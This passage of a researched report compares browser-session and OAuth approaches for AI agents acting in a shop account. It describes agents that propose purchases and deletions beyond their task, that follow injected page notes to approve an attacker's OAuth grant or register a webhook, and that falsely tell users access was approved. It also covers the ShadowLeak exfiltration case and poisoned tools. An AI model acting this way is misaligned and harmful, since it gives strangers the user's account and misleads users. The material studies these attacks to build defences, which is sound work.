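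Johann Hofmann favoured having the specification require agents to get consent before certain actions, without prescribing what the question looks like. Unlike the page and the browser, the agent has the customer's instruction, so it could point out that the customer asked for order 1042 and that this call is for 1043. But an agent that has mistaken a seller's message for the customer's wishes would see no discrepancy.

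If the agent and the page both ask, the customer has to answer twice for one return. Dominic Farolino suggested in May that a tool should declare at registration that it needs the user, so that the agent knows before calling it. `consequentialHint` now gives the agent a similar warning, though it does not guarantee that the user will be asked. Huang objected to pushing developers towards `requestUserInteraction()` at all, because users may already have settled the matter with their agent.

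A further problem comes from agents that run elsewhere. A customer might give instructions from a chat app on a phone while the browser runs on a remote server, where a dialog in the page would appear in front of nobody. Walderman therefore proposed replacing the method with `requestUserInput()`, which would have three modes modelled on a similar feature of MCP:

| Mode | Who displays the question | What it is good for |
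|---|---|---|
| `interactive` | The page, in its own tab | A user who is looking at the browser |
| `form` | The agent, using a form the tool describes | A user who is in a chat app |
| `url` | A separate page that the user opens | Passwords and other sensitive details |

In the form mode, the agent's software can keep the user's answers from the language model, but the software still sees them. The separate page hides them from the software too. Farolino had become sceptical of the form mode because web pages have their own forms, and noted that a tool can already send the user to another page. W3C's minutes of 11 June record an agreement to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the other two.

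That mode is the easiest to build, but the form mode comes closest to a useful question for this customer. The agent could show the shop's order details beside the customer's original instruction. On 1 September, Chrome for Developers still gave `requestUserInteraction()` as the draft's method in its guidance and described consent management across the parties as under discussion.

### Whether people refuse the extra action

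All these proposals assume that people, when asked, will refuse an action that goes beyond the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it. The day's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those goals, and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. There was no attacker, and the assistant proposed these actions on its own.

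One group allowed or denied every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions in advance and let eight run, leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside those categories and ran automatically.

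| | Approving every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it was unclear whether users saved time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

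The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching actions and none that the task required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When they set the rule, they could not have known which actions "never" would block, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

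The 67% approval rate may be inflated, because participants with standing rules saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Those most wary of a category may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count. But this cannot explain the lower rate of blocking, because that figure includes the 31 actions that "never" rules stopped.

Recruitment is another possible weakness, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added people only to the standing-rules group. But the gaps were larger among the initial recruits, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

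The results were just as discouraging in the second group, where the reviewing model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants and they still approved 142 of the 308 requests. A more accurate model could not have reduced that number. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer. A warning that the action was outside the task might have worked better, but Yan did not test one.

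Some approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers might welcome. Other approvals conflicted with what participants had said before the simulation, when they were asked how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, participants in the standing-rules group got a prompt for an action they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of them.

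Yan didn't test session cookies or OAuth approval pages, and no real money or messages were at stake. The four categories were also broad, and narrower rules might have led fewer people to choose "ask". The results apply most directly to confirmations of single actions, which either design can use. They also cast doubt on treating a scope missing from a token as a "never" rule. With step-up authorization, a missing scope works more like "ask", because the refused call sends the customer to another approval page.

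### Broad and narrow requests

An app can also use OAuth to request much more access than its task requires. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 apps that use Google accounts and judged that 50 of them requested more access than their advertised functions needed. One travel feature had to request access to a user's entire mailbox to find flight confirmations, because Gmail's interface offered nothing narrower. The researchers inferred each app's needs from its description, so the count depends partly on their judgement.

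The 62 apps also differed in when they needed data. Seven needed it once, during setup, and 36 needed it only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. The remaining 19 fetched it on a schedule. An ordinary grant lets an app fetch data at any time, so users of the 43 apps in the first two groups were agreeing to access at times when the app didn't need it.

Li and colleagues built OAuthHub to limit what data an app receives and when. It runs on the user's phone or computer, fetches the data from a service such as Google, and passes on only what the app has declared it needs, at the times the app has declared. The service does not have to change anything, but the app's developer has to add OAuthHub as a login option.

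The researchers tested how 100 participants recruited online responded to such requests. Participants were 56% to 78% less likely to deny the narrow requests than the conventional OAuth ones. These are relative figures, so if 50 out of 100 people refused a broad request, for example, between 11 and 22 would refuse the narrow version.

This result is encouraging because it means people pay attention to how much a request covers, and it gives developers a reason of their own to ask for less. But it measures willingness to agree, and people can agree to a request without understanding what it permits. In Yan's simulation, the overreaching actions were also narrow, as specific as a named purchase at a stated price, and participants still approved many of them. A narrow request limits the harm from a wrong answer, but the person still has to judge whether the task requires the action.

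Scope names do not make that judgement easy. In the same work, Yan had three people label 120 MCP tools by what they do, such as spend, send or delete. A simplified set of read, write and admin scopes reproduced all the labels for only 16.7% of the tools, while a language model that read the tools' descriptions did so for 72.5%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, and real scopes such as `gmail.readonly` are more specific than these three. Still, someone who approves `orders:write` at the shop cannot tell from the name whether it covers cancelling an order.

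### Connections that an employer approves

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), can connect an employee's agent without showing the employee an approval page. It moves the decision to the organisation's identity provider, the service through which staff log in to their work applications. The extension was announced as stable on 18 June 2026.

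Suppose the customer also buys office supplies for an employer that has a business account at the shop. An administrator enables the shop's tool server for the purchasing team. When the employee logs in to the assistant with a work account, the assistant asks the identity provider for access to the shop. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and role, then signs a statement that might contain:

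```json
{
  "iss": "https://sso.employer.example",
  "sub": "employee-0417",
  "aud": "https://login.shop.example",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "orders:read orders:write",
  "jti": "a81f...",
  "iat": 1796482800,
  "exp": 1796483100
}
```

The `jti` value uniquely identifies the statement, and the last two values limit it to five minutes in this example. The assistant sends the statement to the shop's authorization server, which checks the signature and the other values and returns an ordinary access token. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind this exchange, leaves the final decision to the shop, whose authorization server can refuse the statement or grant fewer scopes. The statement can also carry the structured details of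 a Rich Authorization Request.

Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* describes how this works in Claude, where the feature is in beta for business customers. Normally, when a tool server returns a 401, Claude displays a "Connect" card and the user logs in. With the extension, Claude makes the exchange in the background and repeats the call, so the employee sees no card or approval page. The method does not work with Dynamic Client Registration, because the identity provider puts a fixed client ID into every statement and the authorization server must already recognise it.

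With the MCP extension, an administrator authorizes a service once and employees get access through the groups and roles they already have, according to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. Without it, each employee has to connect every service separately, and the employer's security team has no central record of who approved what. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, which is much harder to do when employees don't have to pick an account. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls the extension a direct response to organisations that could not adopt MCP without central control over the servers their staff use. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma were among the first services.

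The employer also has a claim to decide, because the orders on a business account belong to the company. If people approve as much overreach as Yan's participants did, one careful decision by an administrator may protect the account better than hundreds of hurried decisions by staff.

The drawback is that the person who gives the agent its tasks may never learn what the agent can reach. WorkOS points out that approval pages also collected choices such as the account, workspace and scopes to use, and that servers must now take these from the signed statement. An administrator has to make those choices in advance for a whole group. If one member of the purchasing team needs `orders:write`, everyone in the group may get it, including colleagues who only check deliveries.

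In *JWT Authorization Grant Interaction Response*, Parecki, Campbell and Liu (2026), two of whom helped write the draft standard, note that autonomous agents may need a user's explicit consent for specific operations, and that financial transactions or deletions may also call for it. The silent exchange has no standard way to request that consent, so the client typically gets an error and has to fall back on the ordinary OAuth login.

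One proposal is for the authorization server to answer a token request with the code `interaction_required` and a web address. The assistant opens the address in the employee's browser, the employee reviews the request, and the assistant then asks for the token again. This would restore the consent question where the shop wants one, such as before it grants access to place orders. But the employee is asked only when the assistant requests a token. Once the assistant has a token with `orders:write`, it can place a second order without asking again, unless the shop adds its own check.

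## What happens when page text steers the agent

Even a shop that adds its own check before a second order has to assume that the agent is acting on its user's request. Prompt injection makes that assumption false, whether the agent uses a browser session or an OAuth grant. The shop receives a genuine cookie or token from the customer's own agent, but someone else has chosen the action.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the attacker's text in a slot that the database never runs as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything it has read, whether the customer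 or the seller wrote it. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's confused deputy.

David C advises assuming that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and relying on limits that don't depend on a language model. Under that assumption, whether the agent holds a session or a narrow token matters a great deal.

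### The seller's message under each credential

Suppose the customer asks where order 1042 is, and the agent reads a seller's message containing hostile instructions. If the agent follows them, the outcome depends on its credential:

| What the message asks for | With the browser session | With a token for `orders:read` |
|---|---|---|
| Return order 1043 | The shop starts the return | The shop refuses |
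| Change the delivery address | The shop changes it, unless it asks for the password again | The shop refuses |
| Send the order history to the seller | The agent can read it and send it through the shop's message form | The agent can read it, but needs another way to send it |

The refusals are an advantage of the token. With step-up authorization, however, the seller's message can still cause a request for the `orders:write` scope, which the customer's task never needed.

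As the last row shows, an agent with a read-only token can still do harm. Many agents can also open web pages, and a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server. OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which writes reports from websites and from accounts the user connects, had this weakness in 2025. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, a single crafted email could make the agent leak private data from a connected Gmail mailbox. The user only had to ask for a report on the inbox. The agent read the crafted email along with the others, added personal details to a web address on the attacker's server, and opened it.

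The data left from OpenAI's cloud, so security software on the user's computer or an employer's network could not detect the transfer. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that the flaw was fixed by early August 2025 and that Radware had seen no real attacks. The agent had permission to read the mail and to browse, and the harm came from combining the two. A scope on the mailbox does not control where the agent sends what it has read.

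### An agent that approves a stranger's access

An agent in a logged-in browser can also give someone else access to the account. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with browser-use, an open-source framework that gives a language model the text of each page and carries out the clicks and typing the model chooses. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hossen ran all the websites on a test server, which treated every request from the agent's browser as coming from the logged-in user.

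In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a planned billing export. An attacker had added a two-sentence note to the page, claiming that an access review was holding up the work and linking to the review. The link led to a page on another origin, where an outside program was requesting access to the user's account, much as on an OAuth consent screen.

The other scenario involved a webhook, a web address to which a service automatically sends notices of account events. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note in the guide supplied an address to register as a webhook, and the service would then have sent the account's billing events there.

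Neither note told the agent to disregard its task. Without a defence, the agent still completed the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When Hossen replaced the attacker's note with a harmless one, the agent attempted the action in none of 92 runs. The harmless version of the consent scenario also left out the link to the approval page, which weakens the comparison. But the 20 harmless webhook runs kept the link to the settings page, and the agent registered no webhooks in those runs.

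The approvals are more troubling than the registrations. A user who delegates whatever setup tasks a guide lists has, in a sense, asked for the webhook, and a hurried employee might have registered the same address. Hossen counts the registration as unauthorized because the user never chose where the billing data would go. In the consent scenario, the user had asked only for a summary. The agent approved even though the approval page displayed an identifier containing the word "privileged" in every run and, in ten runs, included a request to review the details first.

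### A written rule for the model

Hossen then added a rule to the agent's prompt stating that web page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize a grant or a change of access. With this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the attacker's request in 7 of 10 runs. It also failed to complete the approval in 1 of the 10 runs where the user had asked for one.

The rule seemed to work much better on an earlier version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. Those pages used the term "OAuth consent", had addresses that named the parties' roles, and marked the attacker's note as untrusted in the page's code. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the experiment can't establish which difference mattered. With ten runs on each, the true attack success rates are also uncertain, between 35% and 93% on the neutral pages and between 0.3% and 45% on the labelled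 ones. A developer who had tested only the labelled pages would have been far too confident in the rule, since real attackers do not label their notes.

### When the agent answers the consent screen

These approvals undermine OAuth's assumption that the account owner presses the button. In the shop example, the customer is logged in at `login.shop.example` in the browser where the agent works. An attacker publishes a client metadata document, starts a login for that client, and leaves a link where the agent will read it. The agent opens the link and approves. The shop sends the one-time code to the attacker's client, which can exchange it despite PKCE.

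The attacker now has their own token and can use it from their own computer, where the site lists and request filters in the customer's browser don't apply. A browser filter could have blocked the approval, but only if its policy covered the approval page. Many of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found in tool servers require a victim to open a link and approve a login, and a steered agent can do both.

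The two designs are therefore connected. A remote tool server's main safeguard is a grant that a person approves, usually in a browser. An agent that shares that browser and its logins may be able to approve the grant in the person's place.

A service can make this harder by asking for a password or fingerprint before it records a grant, so that a click alone is not enough. Authorization servers that reuse an active login do not ask for either. An employer can also let only administrators approve new clients. Hossen left both safeguards out of the test.

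Asking the real user again doesn't entirely remove the danger, because the user may rely on the agent's account of what happened. Hossen also ran the consent attack with a defence that blocked the approval at the service. In 49 of the 53 runs with this defence, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access review, usually in the attacker's own wording. In two others, the agent falsely said that access had been approved. Hossen compares the agent's final answer to the lure in consent phishing, in which an attacker tricks a person into approving a malicious app, except that here the advice comes from the user's own assistant. The service should therefore report its decision directly to the user.

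### Checking a request against the user's task

The defence that blocked these approvals is the authority envelope gate. An envelope is the list of grants or registrations that a task authorizes. The service receives it before the agent opens any page. If a customer asks a browser agent to connect a new assistant to the shop, the envelope might contain one entry:

```json
[
  {
    "client": "https://assistant.example/oauth/client.json",
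    "account": "customer-58213",
    "scope": "orders:read"
  }
]
```

For a task such as returning order 1042, the list of grants would be empty. When an approval request arrives, the service looks up the client and account in its own record of the pending request and compares them with the envelope. For a webhook, it compares the submitted address with the one in the envelope, character by character. It rejects any request that doesn't match.

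The attacker's note can change the agent's requests without changing which ones the service will accept. The envelope exists before the agent reads the note and contains nothing from the page or the model's output. The agent's prompt also stays the same, so the gate doesn't depend on the model following a rule.

Hossen varied what the user's task named and recorded both the agent's requests and the service's response:

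| What the user's task named | Runs | Runs in which the agent sent a request | Runs in which the service completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant or webhook address, with an attacker's note on the page | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| The same client and account, or the same webhook address, as the request | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| The same client but a different account, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The same client but a different account, with GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

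Once the agent sent its requests, the 70 rejections were certain, because the envelope was empty and there was no other way to perform the action. They mainly confirm that page text steered the model as thoroughly as before. Agents often retried after a rejection, and the service rejected 103 requests across the 70 runs.

The tasks that named a different account from the one on the page are a better test of the comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the account on the page, and the gate caught the mismatch. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch itself and did not approve. An envelope that listed only the client would have allowed Claude's approvals.

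All of this assumes that the envelope is correct. Hossen wrote it by hand in some runs and used a simple program to produce it in the others. The program recognized only two fixed task phrasings and treated every other task as authorizing nothing. Real instructions vary much more. The gate compared the scope only with the service's pending request, not with the task. Hossen acknowledges that a real envelope would have to include the scope, as the shop's does above, because an OAuth client chooses the scope it requests.

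A wrong envelope can block legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a test of limits that software derived from the user's objective alone. The limits cut attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the limits excluded. Those limits covered tools and Hossen's cover grants, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they do show that it is hard to predict what a task will need. Hossen's gate can also block legitimate work when a user asks for "any pending setup tasks". It rejects the address in the guide even if the address is legitimate, and the user has to repeat the request with the address included.

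The service also needs a way to identify sessions driven by an agent, and a channel for receiving the envelope that web pages cannot write to. An organisation that runs agents on its own applications can arrange both, but the shop could not easily do so for a customer who arrives with any browser agent and an ordinary cookie. For webhooks, the comparison could run in the agent's browser, much like CELLMATE's filter, because the request contains the full address. For a consent approval, the comparison needs the service's own record of who is asking for access. The gate covers only the pages where a service installs it, so an attacker may find an ungated page that has the same effect.

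### How often current agents follow such text

The 73 out of 73 is not a general rate for browser agents, because Hossen used one note per scenario and a framework without the reviewing models and confirmation prompts that commercial products add. On the labelled pages, other models and wordings gave lower rates. The older GPT-5.4 approved in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 with a less direct note in small print.

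Newer models also resist these attacks better. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan. Safeguards may explain part of the difference between the two browser results, because the 31% figure excludes them.

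But resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In a small pilot for the least-privilege study, GPT-5.2 followed the injected text in none of 20 runs. The later GPT-5.5 followed Hossen's notes in all 18 attack runs without defences. The tests differed in more than the model, but Hossen's notes may be harder to recognise as attacks because they looked like ordinary parts of the user's work.

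A website also doesn't choose which model its visitors' agents use, and even the user may not know which model handles a particular request. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers the model's safety tests, describes a fallback in which the older Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier blocks a request. The shop therefore has reason to limit what a steered agent can do, even if the best models resist steering well.

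### What a narrow token can stop

One reply is that narrow tokens already provide this limit. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this claim by separating whether the model chooses an action outside the user's task from whether the service carries it out. Most experiments combine the two, although harm occurs only when the service carries out the action.

In the experiment, a model carried out tasks with files, calendars, email or payments and read a text containing an attacker's instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and sent the same request to the service under several kinds of token, resetting the service each time. The kind of token therefore could not affect the model's choice. Each of five small open models ran all 128 scenarios ten times.

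| | Broad token | Tokens limited to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Requests outside the task | 2,054 | The same 2,054 |
| Requests the service carried out | 1,649 | 0 |

With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. The other 405 requests failed for different reasons, so they don't count as requests that a limited token stopped. The limited tokens did not block any request that the task permitted.

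Hagverdiyev points out that the zero follows from the design, since a service that checks each request against a correct list will refuse anything not on it. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the limit held even when the models made thousands of bad choices. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether they completed the user's task correctly.

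These tokens were much narrower than most scopes that services offer. Each listed the actions and specific resources permitted for a single task, and the researcher supplied the list. An equivalent token at the shop would permit a return of order 1042 only, whereas `returns:create` would still let a seller's message trigger a return of order 1043. Shopify's single full-access scope would resemble the experiment's broad token.

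Even the narrower tokens limit only which action the agent takes and what it acts on. In an earlier pilot by Hagverdiyev, the agent made a duplicate payment that the token allowed, because the limit did not account for how often the agent had already paid.

Hagverdiyev also tried a token that works only with a secret key held by the client. This protects against theft, because a thief would also need the key. But it stopped no more of the steered requests than the ordinary limited token did, which is expected when the agent misusing the token is its rightful holder.

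David C cites a rule that goes further. When a model reads something from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a seller's message, the agent could not return a purchase until it restarted without the message. A client with two tokens could enforce this by setting aside the one that permits returns. With a session cookie, the agent's software would have to block the agent's actions itself, because the cookie keeps its full authority.

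### Hostile tools and Chrome's advice to agent builders

Hostile text can also come from the tools themselves. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a third-party script on a page could redirect agents by adding a tool described as a required step. This worked in 59% of runs on average, though they used a software substitute for Chrome's own WebMCP.

Remote tool servers have the same problem, because their tool descriptions also go to the model. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports how seven widely used MCP clients responded to malicious tool descriptions. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to several attacks, including ones that called tools the user had not authorized.

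In guidance published in June 2026, Google warns the makers of agents that use WebMCP about hostile tool definitions and hostile text in the results of legitimate tools, such as a comment on a shop's product page. Google states that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself and recommends several layers of protection. Some of these are fixed rules, under which the agent should keep to relevant origins, treat unlabelled tools as able to change something, reject tool results above a set length, and ask the user to confirm actions as needed.

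Other layers depend on a model. In spotlighting, the agent's software marks outside text and instructs the model to treat it as data. The software can put the text between special tags, which adds little text but may fail if an attacker guesses the closing tag. It can also encode the text in Base64, which prevents that trick but makes the text about a third longer. Hossen's written rule also told the model to distrust page text, but the software did not mark the text, so the 7 successful attacks out of 10 do not show how well spotlighting works. David C agrees that marking makes attacks harder, but warns against products that promise to stop them.

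Google also suggests a classifier that looks for hostile instructions in tool descriptions and results, and a critic, a second model that reviews each planned call. Much like Chrome's own reviewing model, the critic usually doesn't see the page. It would have trouble with Hossen's webhook, where the user asked the agent to do the setup tasks in a guide and the address appeared only in that guide. The critic has nothing to compare the address with unless it sees the page, which would also expose it to the attacker's note.

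## Withdrawing an agent's access

A customer who notices that the agent has returned order 1043 will want to withdraw the agent's access immediately. How to do that depends on whether the agent used the customer's browser session or had its own OAuth grant.

### Ending a session

If the agent works in the customer's own browser, access can end in five ways:

| What happens | What it ends | What still works |
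|---|---|---|
| The customer stops the agent | The agent's next step | The page's tools and the login |
| The customer closes the tab | The tools that page registered | The login, and with it the rest of the site |
| The customer logs out | The session in this browser | Sessions in other browsers |
| The customer ends all sessions from the account page | Every login to the account | At many sites, grants to OAuth clients |
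| The session expires | The session in this browser | Sessions in other browsers |

Stopping the agent can also cancel a call in progress, but this only aborts the request in the browser. If the request has already reached the shop, the shop may still process the return.

Logging out usually takes effect immediately. Once the site deletes its record of the session, every copy of the cookie stops working, including a stolen one. Some sites keep no such record and put signed login details in the cookie itself. Logging out of such a site may delete only the browser's copy, and any other copy works until the expiry date written inside it.

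Expiry is a weak safeguard against a busy agent on many sites, because each request restarts the session's timer. A fixed limit, such as 12 hours after login, ends the session even if the agent is still active.

The main drawback of logging out is that the customer loses access too, because the agent shares the customer's cookie. The customer could instead withdraw the agent's permission for the shop's site, but that relies on the agent's software to enforce the change. An agent with its own browser and login is easier to remove, provided the shop's account page lists sessions separately. If that browser has saved the password, though, the agent may be able to log in again, so the customer also has to change the password.

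### Ending a grant

On the remote route, the desktop assistant may also hold a refresh token. When its access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to `login.shop.example` and gets a new access token without opening the customer's browser. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client can request a refresh token by adding the scope `offline_access`, if the authorization server lists it, but the server decides whether to issue one. Tabata considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents, which can keep working long after the user's first interaction.

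An assistant that has only an access token loses access when the token expires, unless the customer approves it again. If it also has a refresh token, it can renew its access until the authorization server refuses, perhaps because the refresh token has expired or someone has revoked it.

The assistant can request the revocation itself. RFC 7009, an OAuth standard from 2013, defines the message:

```http
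POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=vF9dft4q...&token_type_hint=refresh_token
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
```

Under RFC 7009, when a client asks to revoke a refresh token, the authorization server cancels it. If the server can also revoke access tokens, it should cancel those issued under the same grant. However, the Model Context Protocol does not base its authorization rules on RFC 7009, so a "Disconnect" button in an assistant may delete only the assistant's copy of the tokens and leave the grant in place at the website.

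Removing the assistant in the shop's account settings is safer, because it does not depend on the assistant. An organisation can also block a client for everyone. With Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the employer's identity provider stops signing statements for the client, so the assistant cannot get another token that way.

### A 60-minute token revoked after 10 minutes

Suppose the shop issues a 60-minute access token at 14:00, and the customer removes the assistant at 14:10. The authorization server deletes the grant and will refuse any renewal, but the tool server may still accept the token until it expires at 15:00.

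The shop's sample token was self-contained, so the tool server can check it with a public key it already has, without contacting the authorization server. Removing the assistant changes nothing in the token, which therefore passes every check until 15:00:

```text
time the token outlives the grant = lifetime − age at revocation
                                  = 60 − 10 = 50 minutes
```

A tool server can avoid the delay by asking the authorization server about the token on every call, a procedure known as token introspection. After 14:10 the answer is `"active": false`, and the tool server returns a 401. This adds a request to each call, and the tools stop working whenever the authorization server is down. Many services therefore compromise:

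| How the tool server checks | Latest time the assistant can make a call |
|---|---|
| Self-contained token, valid for 60 minutes | 15:00 |
| Self-contained tokens, valid for 5 minutes each | 14:15 |
| Lookup, with each answer reused for up to 5 minutes | 14:15 |
| Lookup on every call | 14:10 |

Once revocation takes effect, it is more selective than logging out. The customer stays logged in to the shop, and other assistants keep their own grants. But every copy of the assistant may share one client ID, so the settings page might list the copies on the customer's laptop and phone as a single entry.

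A grant can also last much longer than an in-page tool. The tool needs an open page, but an assistant with a refresh token can return orders when the customer's browsers are all closed. A customer who tried an assistant once in January may have forgotten by June that it still has access. Cloud browsers reduce this difference because they stay logged in between tasks.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

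In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their other software. Salesloft, which owns Drift, reported on its *Trust Center* that the intruder got into the company's GitHub account and then took customers' tokens from Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud.

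Most of the known misuse was at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support requests. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft, date it from 8 August at the earliest. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what happened to its own data. Together, the three accounts give this sequence:

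| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder copies code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
| 8 August | First known use of the tokens at Salesforce |
| 9 August | The intruder uses Drift's email tokens on a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The intruder exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
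| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the misuse of the email tokens, which it revokes |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The revocation on 20 August cut off every Salesforce connection at once, and customers could restore theirs by logging in again. But it came 12 days after the first known misuse. The export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes and ended more than three days before the revocation. Checking each token's status would not have stopped it, because nobody had yet revoked anything. The check would matter if a thief were still active at the time of the revocation, since a token that works for 50 minutes after its grant is revoked leaves ample time for such an export.

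The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The email tokens were not revoked until about 19 days after they were misused. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

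Salesloft later replaced the keys that identified Drift as an OAuth client, which invalidated all the affected tokens. It could not do the same for static API keys, so customers who had connected Drift with them had to revoke each key themselves in the settings of the service that had issued it. Central revocation is therefore an advantage of OAuth grants over static keys, though someone must first discover the theft.

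### Similar thefts in 2026

Context, whose AI Office Suite let agents act in users' other applications, also had difficulty discovering the extent of an intrusion. According to its *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, the company stopped the intrusion in March and shut the product down. It learned only in April, with information from the hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down a product does not by itself cancel its grants, because the service that issued a token controls whether it still works.

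One of the stolen tokens apparently gave the intruder access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a customer of Context, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder took over the employee's account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). A narrower grant might have limited the damage during the weeks when nobody knew about the theft.

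In June, an intruder stole the tokens that connected Klue, a market intelligence service, to its customers' software. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the intruder got in on 11 June with an old credential for an abandoned prototype, then added code to Klue's system that collected the tokens. Datadog Security Labs notes that Klue had never decommissioned that credential, though it should have done so long before.

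Klue detected the breach on 12 June, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator. On 17 June, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled the Klue app's connection for all customers. Such a block means that hundreds of companies don't have to act separately, but it also disconnects companies whose tokens the thief never used.

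Token theft is hard to detect because the service receives a valid token from a known app. Microsoft (2026) found that thieves' activity in such attacks often looked just like the integration's normal work and set off no sign-in warnings.

### Tying a session to one device

Infostealers, malicious programs that copy credentials from a computer, also steal session tokens for AI services. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) warns that a thief can reuse these tokens without logging in, and so without providing a second factor such as a code from a phone.

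Device Bound Session Credentials, a browser feature developed by Google, limits how long a copied cookie works. When the customer logs in, the browser creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware, which can sign with the key without revealing it. The shop stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that lasts only, say, ten minutes. To renew the cookie, the browser has to sign a new challenge from the shop with the private key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't renew it there, so it stops working within ten minutes.

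Google released the feature in Chrome 146 for Windows in April 2026 and announced that macOS would follow. The feature protects only sessions at sites that support it, and a computer without suitable hardware falls back to ordinary cookies.

The feature should stop a cookie that the customer has imported into an agent's separate browser from working for long. It does not restrict an agent in the customer's own browser, because that browser renews the cookie no matter who is using the browser. Access tokens can have similar protection, like the key-bound tokens that Hagverdiyev tested. At Drift, such tokens would have helped only if the intruder could not also use the keys.

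### What remains after access ends

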